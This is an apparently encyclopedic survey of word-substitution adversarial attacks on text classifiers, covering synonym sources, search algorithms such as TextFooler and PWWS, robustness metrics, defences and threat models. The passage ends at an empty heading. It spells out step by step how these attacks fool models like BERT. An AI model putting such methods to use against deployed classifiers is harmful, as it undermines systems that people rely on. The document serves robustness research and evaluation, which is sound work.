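# Word-substitution attacks as a robustness benchmark for language models

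## Adversarial examples in text

A word-substitution attack replaces words in a text with words of similar meaning until a language model changes its answer, although a human reader's answer should stay the same. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The network correctly classified a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative. When an attack program changed "found" to "discovered", the network classified the review as positive, though the edit is unlikely to change a human reader's answer.

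Researchers use word-substitution attacks as a benchmark, and they consider a model more robust the more swaps it withstands. They disagree about how much the benchmark measures. Some swaps meant to preserve a text's meaning may change it, and a model that withstands all of them may still fail on a typing error or a reworded sentence.

### From images to text

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err, while the correct answer should stay the same. The term comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. For an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they minimised the size of a perturbation r subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel staying in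 its legal range. The changes were nearly invisible. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Image researchers are still working on the problem, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why a tiny change to an image should not affect a classifier, and why it does. Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change below that precision. But suppose a simple model adds up n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. Shifting every pixel by a tiny amount ε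 in the direction that raises the sum increases it by εmn, which is large if there are enough pixels, even though no single pixel changes noticeably.

People cannot see the changes an image attack makes, so the attacker needs almost no argument that the correct answer has stayed the same.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng et al., 2019) lists three differences between images and text. Words are discrete, unlike pixel values, so an attacker cannot change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. Readers can see any change to a text. A small change can also alter the meaning of a text. Deleting one "not" may reverse a verdict, whereas changing one pixel does not turn a cat into another animal. Anyone who attacks a text model therefore needs a reason to believe that the correct answer has not changed. Much of the dispute over word substitutions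 is about how good that reason is.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni et al., 2022) sorts text attacks by the size of the unit they change. Character-level attacks insert, delete or swap letters, and a spell-checker can catch many of the resulting misspellings. Word-level attacks act on whole words. A word substitution, in the strict sense, keeps the number and order of words the same. Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the text or add new sentences that should not affect the answer.

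### The first attacks on text

One early attack on text chose replacement words without considering their meaning. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked a network they had trained on about 2,000 film reviews, using full access to its parameters. For a given word, their program calculated which way the word's numerical representation would have to move to weaken the network's current answer. It then replaced the word with the one from a 10,000-word dictionary that lay most nearly in that direction, and repeated this with other words until the answer flipped. The attack made the network wrong on every training review by changing 9 words on average, in reviews of about 71 words.

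The altered texts read badly. In "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", the program replaced "I" with "Excellent". A reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, but would immediately notice that the sentence is garbled. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work. They showed that a few strongly positive or negative words could change the network's output, which is a weaker finding than showing that it fails on ordinary rewording.

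In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang left the original text unchanged and added distracting sentences to it. Zhang and colleagues credit them with the first attack on a text network, although an attack on film reviews came a year earlier. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) returned to replacing words, this time under restrictions. Each replacement had to be close in meaning to the original word and fit the surrounding text, and the attack could change at most 20% of the words in a review. The attacker could only submit texts to the model and see its answers and confidence scores. A search procedure modelled on natural selection chose among the permitted replacements.

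With these limits, the attack still changed the model's classification of 97% of the film reviews tested. In one review, it changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The model's classification changed from negative with 78% confidence to positive with about 60%. A person might have written the new version, unlike "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". Jia and colleagues based their lists of allowed words on these restrictions.

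### Where the similar words come from

An attack program needs a list of replacements for each word. The list determines what the test measures, because a changed answer may be correct if the replacement changes the text's meaning.

One source of substitute words is word vectors, which are lists of numbers, often 300 long, that each represent a word. Stanford NLP's *GloVe*, a widely used set, derives them from counts of how often words occur near one another in a large body of text. Training adjusts the numbers so that the dot product of two words' vectors matches the logarithm of the probability that the words occur together. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with vectors close to each other. The nearest neighbours of "frog" include "frogs", "toad" and "rana", a genus of frogs.

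Opposites also appear in similar contexts, such as "an expensive restaurant" and "an inexpensive restaurant". In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive", and "west" was first among those of "east". An attack that took substitutes from such a list would often reverse the meaning of the text, and the model's correct response would then be counted as an error.

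Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance d between two words as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and it minimises the sum of three penalties:

- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d), which disappears once the two vectors stand at right angles or further apart;
- for each pair of synonyms, d itself, which pulls the two together;
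- for each pair of words that were neighbours at the start, any increase in their distance, which keeps the rest of the original arrangement roughly in place.

After the adjustment, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". This list is much better, but "afford" is still not a synonym. Agreement between GloVe distances and human similarity ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect. Agreement among human raters was 0.67.

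Small errors of this sort also add up. Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as the same word, so that swapping them would have no effect. When they followed chains of neighbours through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 words fell into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Neighbouring words in a chain have similar vectors, but words further apart can have opposite meanings. Partly for this reason, Jia and colleagues allow an attack to replace each word only once, with a neighbour of the original word.

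WordNet, a hand-compiled, machine-readable dictionary, avoids the trouble with opposites. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, describes how it groups English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into sets of synonyms, one for each sense, and records antonyms separately. Its weakness is that many words have several senses, and WordNet does not identify which one a given sentence uses. The noun "leaf", for example, belongs to three sets: one for the part of a plant, with "foliage"; one for a sheet of paper, with "folio"; and one for the hinged or detachable flap of a table or door, where "leaf" stands alone. Princeton University's *README file for WordNet 1.7.1* defines the members of a set as interchangeable "in some context", but an attack requires words that are interchangeable in the specific sentence being altered.

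An attacker can also use a masked language model to choose replacements that suit the context. As *BERT* (2018) describes, such a model learns to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. The attacker hides a word in a review and takes the model's top predictions as replacements. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) did this in *BAE* because synonym rules often produced words that fitted the sentence badly. Their attack can also insert words, so it is not limited to substitution. The predictions tend to be fluent, but they can change the meaning of the sentence, so the attack needs a separate check on meaning. For example, both "superb" and "dreadful" fit in "the acting was ___".

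### The two standard test tasks

Alzantot and colleagues tested their attack on two tasks, and Jia and colleagues kept both.

In the first task, a model reads an IMDB film review and decides whether it is positive or negative. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* supplies 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all of them strongly worded. According to the teaching notebook *lesson4 imdb.ipynb*, a review counts as negative if the reviewer gave the film 4 or less out of 10 and positive if the score was 7 or more, and the dataset excludes reviews with scores in between. This gap suits word substitution because a slightly stronger or weaker adjective should seldom turn a negative review into a positive one, or the reverse. The reviews are also long, averaging 229 words, so an attacker has many words to try replacing.

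The second task is natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The usual dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built from photo captions and described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They showed paid workers a caption and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The corpus has 570,152 pairs, 10,000 of them for testing. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still uses it to test large language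 models.

By convention, the attacker may change only the hypothesis, which averages about eight words. In one pair, the premise describes a runner in purple striving for the finish line, and the hypothesis describes a runner who wants to head for it. Alzantot and colleagues replaced "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis, which changed the model's answer from entailment to contradiction. Their attack succeeded on 70% of the pairs it tried, a lower rate than on the reviews, and they attributed the difference to the short sentences.

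A word swap that would be harmless in a film review can change the correct label in SNLI. For example, a caption about dogs entails a sentence about animals but not one about puppies. People also sometimes disagree on the unaltered pairs. When Bowman and colleagues collected five judgments for each of about 57,000 pairs, all five matched for only 58% of pairs, though at least three matched for 98%.

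### Five ways to score a model

Papers on these attacks report several percentages that look alike but have different meanings. Suppose a model classifies nine of ten reviews correctly. An attack program then finds word swaps that fool the model on six of those nine, leaving three. Checking every combination of allowed words for those three would show that the attack missed one that fools the model on another review, so only two reviews are safe from every allowed substitution. A mathematical proof method establishes this for one of the two and reaches no conclusion about the other.

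| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | unaltered texts that the model classifies correctly | 9 of 10 |
| Accuracy under attack | texts still classified correctly after a given attack has tried to alter them | 3 of 10 |
| Attack success rate | attempted texts on which the attack makes the model err | 6 of 9 |
| Robust accuracy | texts classified correctly under every allowed combination of words | 2 of 10 |
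| Certified accuracy | texts for which a proof guarantees a correct answer under every allowed combination | 1 of 10 |

The attack success rate is measured only over examples the model first classified correctly, while accuracy under attack is measured over all examples. This can make a poor model look sturdier than a good one. Suppose one model classifies nine of ten reviews correctly and loses six of them to the attack, while another classifies four correctly and loses one. Both have 30% accuracy under attack, but the attack success rate is 67% for the first and 25% for the second. Alzantot and colleagues report a 97% attack success rate against a model with 90% clean accuracy, which corresponds to an accuracy under attack of roughly 3%.

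Researchers can rarely compute robust accuracy exactly, because a text can have too many permitted versions to check. In the set-up of Jia and colleagues, the median film review has 10^31. Researchers instead use accuracy under attack as an upper bound, since the search may miss a successful attack, and certified accuracy as a lower bound, since a proof may fail on a text that is in fact safe. For an ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 89%, Jia and colleagues measured 7.9% accuracy under attack and 0.1% certified accuracy, so its robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

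## How attacks choose and search for substitutions, and what their scores mean

A model's accuracy under attack depends on the attack as well as the model. A word-substitution attack combines a source of candidate words, constraints that exclude unsuitable candidates, and a search through the remaining combinations. The source and constraints determine which altered texts the attacker may use, and the search determines how many of them the attacker tries.

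Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that a text of W words with T possible substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. No attacker can try them all, so the attacks below all try to find a version that fools the model within a few hundred or a few thousand tries. In most of these attacks, the attacker sees only the model's answers and confidence scores.

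### The genetic attack

Alzantot and colleagues built their 2018 attack around a small routine, called Perturb, that changes one word:

1. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors and skipping articles and prepositions.
2. It collects the word's eight nearest neighbours and drops any that lie further away than a set distance.
3. A language model rates how well each neighbour fits the surrounding words, and the routine keeps the best four.
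4. It inserts whichever of the four most raises the model's score for the wrong answer.

The program runs Perturb 60 times on the original review to produce the first generation of altered reviews. It submits each version to the model and uses the wrong answer's score as that version's fitness. If the fittest version fools the model, the attack ends. Otherwise, the program carries that version over unchanged and fills the rest of the next generation with offspring. For each offspring, it draws two parents, favoring fitter versions, and takes the word at each position from one parent or the other at random. This step, called crossover, can combine useful swaps from different versions. Perturb then mutates the offspring by changing one more word. The attack fails if 20 generations pass without success or if it has to change too many words.

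Alzantot and colleagues also ran Perturb greedily on a single version of each review to measure what the population added. The greedy attack fooled the model on 52% of reviews and changed 19% of the words, while the full attack fooled it on 97% and changed 14.7%.

The language-model filter in step 3 makes the attack much harder. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) reports that the filter removes about 65% of the candidate words on average. A model that withstands the genetic attack has therefore been tested on far fewer texts than the word list alone would allow.

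### Greedy attacks

A greedy attack takes less computation. It ranks the words of a text by how much they affect the model's output, then works down the ranking, makes the most damaging swap at each word and never revises an earlier swap.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, proposed an attack known as PWWS. Its candidates are WordNet synonyms. For the name of a person, place or organisation, PWWS also allows a common name of the same type that never appears in texts with the correct label, which is hardly a synonym. The ranking uses two numbers for each word i, where P(y | x) is the model's probability for the correct label y given the text x:

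- the saliency, s_i = P(y | x) − P(y | x with word i marked as unknown), which measures how much the model relies on the word;
- the best drop, ΔP_i = P(y | x) − P(y | x with word i replaced by its most damaging candidate).

PWWS combines a word's saliency s_i with ΔP_i, the drop in the true label's probability from the word's best replacement, into a score H_i = ΔP_i · e^(s_i) / Σ_k e^(s_k). It then makes the swaps from the highest score down until the predicted label changes. Saliencies are differences between probabilities, so they lie between −1 and 1, and the exponential shrinks the relative differences between them. A word with saliency 0.3 gets only about 1.35 times the weight of a word with saliency 0. In practice, the ranking depends mostly on ΔP_i. PWWS also chooses every replacement based on the original text and does not reconsider a choice after earlier swaps have changed the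 context.

Ren and colleagues tested how much the ranking helps. On IMDB reviews, one network's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 5.5% under PWWS. It fell to 10.0% when the program took words in reading order and made the most damaging swap for each, and to 45.4% when it substituted synonyms at random. Random substitution, which doesn't use the model's scores, therefore caused about half the drop that PWWS did. The ranking mostly reduced the share of words replaced, from 15.1% in the reading-order version to 3.8% in PWWS.

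TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, became one of the standard attacks. It measures a word's importance by deleting the word and recording how far the score of the correct label falls. If the deletion already changes the label, the rise in the new label's score counts too. Function words such as "the" and "when" are off limits. For each remaining word, in order of importance, TextFooler does the following:

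1. It takes up to 50 nearest neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
2. It keeps those with the same part of speech as the original word.
3. It inserts each one and compares the sentences before and after with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. It discards candidates whose similarity falls below a threshold.
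4. If any survivor changes the model's answer, it returns the one with the highest sentence similarity. If none does, it keeps the swap that most lowers the correct label's score and moves on to the next word.

In the published pseudocode, step 3 compares each new version with the version just before it, not with the original, so small losses of similarity can add up over many swaps.

Jin and colleagues trained BERT, which was new and powerful at the time, on each task and then attacked it with TextFooler. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, changing 6.1% of words and using 1,134 queries per review. It reduced the accuracy of two older kinds of network to 0.0% and 0.3%.

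A year later, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced BERT-Attack in *BERT-ATTACK*, which uses BERT to generate the candidates. The attack ranks words by hiding each one and measuring how far the correct label's raw score falls, and it considers only the top few. It then takes a copy of BERT that has not been trained for the task and collects the words it rates most likely at each position. Unlike the masking method described earlier, it leaves the original word visible while BERT makes these predictions. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well, and Li, Ma and colleagues wanted candidates closer to the original word. Leaving the word visible is also quicker, because one pass through BERT gives candidates for every position. For sentiment tasks, the attack uses a separate word list to remove antonyms.

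*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) takes candidate substitutions from HowNet, a hand-made resource that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. This rule yields more candidates than WordNet does. The attack searches for a combination of substitutions with particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly changes a group of altered texts. Each text tends to adopt words from its own best version so far and from the best version found by the whole group, with some random swaps mixed in. The attack fooled one IMDB model on every review tried.

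| Attack | Candidate words | Main filters | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | nearest counter-fitted vectors | distance, language model | population with crossover and mutation |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms, similar names | none beyond the word lists | greedy, by saliency and best drop |
| TextFooler | nearest counter-fitted vectors | part of speech, sentence similarity | greedy, by effect of deleting a word |
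| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions in context | antonym list, sentence similarity | greedy, by effect of hiding a word |
| Sememe attack | words with matching sememes | part of speech | particle swarm |

Li, Ma and colleagues compared three of these on BERT models. On IMDB, accuracy fell to 11.4% under BERT-Attack, 13.6% under TextFooler and 45.7% under the genetic attack, which they ran on only 50 reviews. The genetic attack needed about 6,500 queries per review, compared with 454 for BERT-Attack. The three attacks differ in candidates and filters as well as in search, so it is unclear from these figures whether its search method or another part made the genetic attack less effective.

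### A greedy attack on one sentence

The following example, with invented scores, shows a greedy attack in the style of TextFooler. A model classifies "a slow film with a weak ending" as "negative" with a score of 0.90. The attack succeeds if it lowers that score below 0.50.

The program first deletes each content word in turn. The score is 0.60 without "weak", 0.78 without "slow", 0.86 without "ending" and 0.89 without "film", so the program starts with "weak" and finishes with "film".

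| Word | Candidates and resulting scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| weak | feeble 0.82, flimsy 0.74, frail 0.63 | use "frail" |
| slow | sluggish 0.71, leisurely 0.54 | use "leisurely" |
| ending | finale 0.52 | use "finale" |
| film | movie 0.53 | keep "film" |

The program ends with "a leisurely film with a frail finale", at 0.52. The label is still "negative", the attack has failed, and the sentence goes into the tally as one that the model withstood. (Whether "leisurely" is a fair swap for "slow" is a separate question.)

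But suppose the model gives "a leisurely film with a flimsy ending" a score of 0.46. This version uses only permitted words, and the model misclassifies it. The program never tested it because "flimsy" was less effective than "frail" while "slow" was still in the sentence. The program tested seven of the 47 altered versions that the word lists allow. It would have found the error if it had kept the two best versions after each word instead of one.

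### Why a score is only an upper bound

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the attack keeps to the permitted words. Even then, as the example shows, robust accuracy may be lower than the score, because a failed attack may not have tried a version that the model gets wrong.

The choice of search can make a large difference to an attack's success rate. Yoo and colleagues held the candidates and constraints fixed and varied only the search. Against a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews, with candidates from counter-fitted vectors, the attack success rate was 29.9% when the search took words in random order, 37.6% with a genetic algorithm, 39.5% with a plain greedy search that reconsidered all the words after each swap, and 47.2% with particle swarm search. Testing with only the weakest search would have made the model seem noticeably sturdier than it was, and even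 47.2% is only the best result from these particular searches.

To achieve the extra successes, particle swarm search used about 20,000 queries per review, compared with 61 for the random order. Beam search keeps several of the best versions at each step. Averaged over all the tests, particle swarm search used over six times as many queries as the widest beam, but its success rate was only 1.2% higher.

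Changing the word list mattered more than changing the search. With HowNet candidates, even an attack using the random order fooled the same Yelp model on 72.3% of reviews, well above the best search's rate with counter-fitted vectors. A higher success rate may therefore come from a better search or from looser rules about which words count as similar. Yoo and colleagues complain that earlier papers often changed both at once and credited the search.

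### Confidence scores that mislead the search

All the searches so far use the model's confidence to choose swaps. They keep a swap if it lowers the correct label's score even a little, whether or not the model's answer changes. If the score stops moving, the search has no basis for choosing swaps, although the model may be as easy to fool as before.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed how easily this happens. A classifier first computes a raw score l_c, called a logit, for each class c, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

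P(c | x) = e^(l_c / T) / Σ_k e^(l_k / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change which is largest, so temperature changes the model's probabilities but not its answers. Suppose the correct class's logit leads the other by 4, and a swap cuts the lead to 3. At T = 1, the probability of the correct class drops from 0.98 to 0.95, so the attacker can see that the swap helped. At T = 0.05, the leads become 80 and 60, and a computer will normally round both probabilities to 1, so the attacker cannot see that the same swap helped.

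Raina and colleagues tried this on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, trained to classify short film reviews. They lowered the temperature after training and changed nothing else, so the model gave the same answer to every text as before. Accuracy still rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.4% to 59.3% under PWWS, which would have been an impressive defence by the usual standard.

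The attacker can undo the trick by using ordinary labelled reviews to choose a new temperature at which the model's confidence roughly matches how often it is right. The attacker then runs the search against the rescaled scores and submits the resulting texts to the original model. This brought accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.8%.

The deception can be unintentional. Raina and colleagues found that some methods of training for robustness, especially those that rescale the training signal to a fixed size at each step, produce extremely confident models as a side effect. One such model's accuracy under TextFooler fell from 56.5% to 18.4% once they corrected the temperature, about the same as a model with no defence. They recommend this correction in every robustness test. Training at a high temperature gave a smaller gain that remained after the correction, raising accuracy under TextFooler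 from 18.8% to 26.8%.

Defences that take a vote raise the same problem. These defences make many randomly altered copies of a text, classify each copy and combine the results. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested one, SAFER, on news articles. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the copies' logits and 78.6% when it counted votes and reported the vote shares as its confidence. The copies usually agree, so the vote shares are near 100% and barely change when one word is swapped. Li, Xu and colleagues considered the voting figures unfair to other defences and advised researchers to average the logits.

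Some attacks don't use confidence scores. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, assume that the attacker sees only the model's answer. Their attack first replaces words with random synonyms, in up to 30% of positions, until the answer changes. It then restores as many of the original words as it can while keeping the answer wrong. Finally, it uses a genetic search to look for versions closer in meaning to the original that still fool the model. Changing the model's temperature doesn't affect this attack, because every answer stays the same. It would make sense to test any defence that changes a model's confidence against at least one such attack.

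### Standard attacks and fixed rules

By 2020 researchers had published many attacks, each with its own code, word lists and test texts. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced a software library that puts these attacks in a common form. The library describes each attack by the three parts used above and a goal, such as "any wrong label". A recipe is a particular choice of these four parts. At the time of the paper, the library had recipes for 16 published attacks, some of which edit characters instead of replacing words, and 82 trained models to try them on.

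With a shared library, researchers can run many attacks on one model, and the scores can differ so widely that a robustness figure means very little without the attack's name. Morris and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 3,000 sentences from film reviews, and it classified 77.3% of unaltered test sentences correctly. Its accuracy under attack was 2.2% with TextFooler, 25.5% with Garg and Ramakrishnan's BERT-based attack, and 64.6% with HotFlip, which uses the network's gradients to choose words and can make only a few changes.

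Two papers can both report results "under PWWS" after running different attacks. TextAttack's recipe for PWWS leaves out the swapping of named entities, because that would require the full dataset and its correct labels in advance.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* went further and fixed the rules for comparing defences. Li, Xu and colleagues imposed four limits on every attack:

- the altered text must have a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original;
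- each word may have at most 50 candidates;
- the attack may change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review, or 30% in a news article, which is much shorter;
- the number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words.

They also barred defenders from using the attacker's word list. Several published defences had trained on the same synonyms the attacker would later use. Training on the attacker's list helps a lot. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on news articles was 46.6% with that list and 31.8% with a different one.

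The table gives some of their results for BERT models on IMDB, as percentages of test reviews classified correctly.

| Defence | Unaltered | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Adding attacked texts to the training data | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| SAFER, averaging logits | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
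| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

The most successful defence, FreeLB++, was Li, Xu and colleagues' own modification of an existing method, and it needed no synonym list. During training, it shifts the word vectors over several steps in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model on the shifted vectors. The original method kept these shifts very small. FreeLB++ removed the limit and took more steps, and the model became more accurate on both altered and unaltered reviews.

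The ranking of defences depends on the attack. On news articles, FreeLB++ led under TextFooler with 51.5%, but under BERT-Attack it scored 41.8%, below the 49.5% scored by RanMASK, a defence that hides random words and combines the model's answers.

These scores are still upper bounds on robustness, and the limits on the attacks make those bounds looser. Li, Xu and colleagues left out the genetic and particle swarm attacks, which were slow and did poorly within the query limit. This allows a fair and practical comparison of defences, but an attacker who made more queries or changed 15% of a review might do considerably better against all of them.

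### Evolutionary search in 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) presents a genetic attack called GAversary. Like the 2018 attack, it breeds a population of altered texts, but it differs mainly in how it finds candidate words. It hides a word, uses up to four words on either side to estimate a vector for the gap, and takes the words whose vectors are nearest. It then inserts the candidate that pushes the model furthest towards a wrong answer.

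On short film reviews, GAversary cut one network's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%. Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack cut it to 27.6%, and A2T, a fast greedy attack from 2021, cut it to 44.3%. GAversary cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%. News articles were much harder to attack, and BERT still classified 73.2% of them correctly.

GAversary made these gains under looser rules. It has no part-of-speech or sentence-similarity filter, and it changed 21.4% of the words on the first network, against 12.9% for Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack. Some of its swaps are plainly bad, such as "cascade over per screen" for "cascade over the screen". Singh and colleagues did not give the three attacks the same candidates and constraints, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from the genetic search itself.

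They also did not compare GAversary with TextFooler. In 2019, on the same collection of short reviews, TextFooler lowered the accuracy of a network of the first type from 78.0% to 2.8% by changing 14.3% of the words, and that of BERT from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7%. The comparison is rough because the two teams attacked separately trained models, but it gives little reason to think that the newer search finds more errors than a greedy one from seven years earlier. The most recent model that either team attacked was BERT, released in 2018.

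## The case for starting with word substitutions

The attacks described so far differ in their word lists, filters and limits, so their scores are hard to compare. In 2019 Jia and colleagues instead started by specifying which altered texts an attacker may use, and then asked whether a model classifies every one of them correctly. They hoped the work would be "a stepping stone" towards robustness against a wider range of attacks that is harder to define.

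Dong, Luu and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* that robustness to word substitutions has "a well-defined and widely acceptable form", and called it "a fundamental stepping-stone towards broader robustness in natural language processing". The fullest argument for starting with word substitutions is in Jia's doctoral thesis, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (2020).

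### The threat model

A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that even researchers with no interest in security need one, because a scientific claim must be falsifiable. If a team says its model is robust without specifying which changes to the text are allowed, either no experiment can refute the claim, because the team can dismiss any failure as unfair, or anyone can refute it by replacing the whole text.

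Jia and colleagues specify the changes as follows. A text x consists of the words x_1 to x_L and has the correct label y. Each position i has a substitution set S(x, i), which contains the original word x_i and every word that may replace it. The perturbation set contains every text that takes one allowed word at each position:

B(x, y) = { (x̃, y) : x̃_i ∈ S(x, i) for every i }

A model is robust at x if it gives the label y to every text in this set. The formula assumes that the original label y is still correct for all of these texts, so whoever chooses the substitution sets has to make sure that it is.

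The attacker chooses independently at each position, so the number of texts is the product of the sizes of the substitution sets. Take the three-word review "Awful film, really":

| Position | Substitution set | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | awful, dreadful, terrible, horrible | 4 |
| 2 | film, movie, picture | 3 |
| 3 | really, truly | 2 |

This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 texts, including the original. Six differ from the original in one word, eleven in two, and six in all three.

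The number of possible texts grows very quickly with length. Jia and colleagues report a median of 10^31 texts for an IMDB review and a maximum of 10^271. A review reaches the median if 103 of its words have one alternative each. A computer checking a billion texts a second would need about 300 trillion years to check that many. Dong and colleagues report an average of 6^108, or roughly 10^84, which is equivalent to six choices at each of 108 positions.

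### Fixing the rules in advance

Jia and colleagues took their candidate words from Alzantot and colleagues, whose attack swapped one word at a time and judged each new candidate against the current text. Each swap could therefore change which other swaps were allowed. In "the actors were good", a language model would probably reject replacing "were" with "was", but the same replacement would look fine if the attack had already changed "actors" to "actor".

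The attack could also replace the same word repeatedly, and the meaning could drift a little each time. For example, it might turn "cold" into "cool" and later "cool" into "trendy". To check whether an altered text was legal, a researcher would have had to look for a sequence of legal swaps that led to it.

Jia and colleagues made three changes:

- They computed every substitution set once, from the original text, and allowed at most one swap per position.
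- They used a faster language model that could take in six words on either side of the swap, where Alzantot and colleagues had used one. A neighbour w stays in S(x, i) if log P(passage with w) ≥ log P(passage with x_i) − 5.
- They applied the language-model filter only in testing. In training, the model had to withstand all the neighbours, so that it would not specialise in the choices of one particular filter.

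The filter is lenient. If the logarithms are natural ones, a swap may make the passage almost 150 times less likely and still pass.

The new rules are looser in one respect, the number of words an attacker can change. Alzantot and colleagues let their attack change at most 20% of the words in a review, whereas the perturbation set includes texts in which every replaceable word has changed. The filter also tests each swap with the rest of the sentence unchanged, so two swaps that each fit the original may clash when an attacker combines them.

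A fixed list can also give a model an easy way to look robust. The counter-fitted vocabulary has 50,000 words, and words outside it have no substitutes, so a model could pass the test by relying on them. Jia and colleagues considered this cheating and deleted those words from the reviews. But 24,389 words inside the vocabulary have no substitutes either, and these stayed in the reviews.

### The comparison with pixels

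The usual threat model for images lets an attacker change every pixel, but each only by a small amount. Jia and colleagues describe their threat model as similar because the attacker may change every word by a small amount. Both models limit the change at each position but not the total change. This shared structure let them adapt interval bound propagation, a proof method from image recognition.

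The comparison with pixels doesn't suit every version of the word-swap test. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allowed the attacker only a few swaps per sentence, up to three in training and six in testing. Giving each position its own range, as with pixels, would have let every word change at once, so they had to describe the allowed changes with a tighter shape.

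The comparison is also weaker in how it defines a "small" change. A word substitution is small if the two words' counter-fitted vectors are close together, so the comparison is only as good as those vectors.

### Rules that a program can check

A program can decide whether an altered review is allowed by checking each word against the substitution set for the original word. This takes 229 lookups for an average IMDB review. No such procedure exists for paraphrases in general, because someone has to judge whether the new sentence means the same as the old one.

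Jia's thesis takes the Turing test as the ideal, because the human interrogator may ask anything and a machine can pass only if it is ready for every question. But the test gives researchers no guidance on what to work on, and no current model could meet its standard. Most robustness research therefore restricts the attacker to certain kinds of change to the input. Researchers can then agree on whether a reported failure counts, and someone who proves a model robust can state exactly what the proof covers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly argues that formal limits on the attacker let researchers compare robustness under the same conditions.

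A program can check whether a word is on the list, but not whether it is a synonym. Two teams with different lists therefore have different tests, even though each test is well defined, and Yoo and colleagues found that the choice of list can matter more than the choice of search method. Dong and colleagues claim that word substitutions are "well-defined" and "widely acceptable". The form of the rules is enough to make them well-defined, but whether they are widely acceptable depends on which words are on the list.

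### Changes that readers should accept

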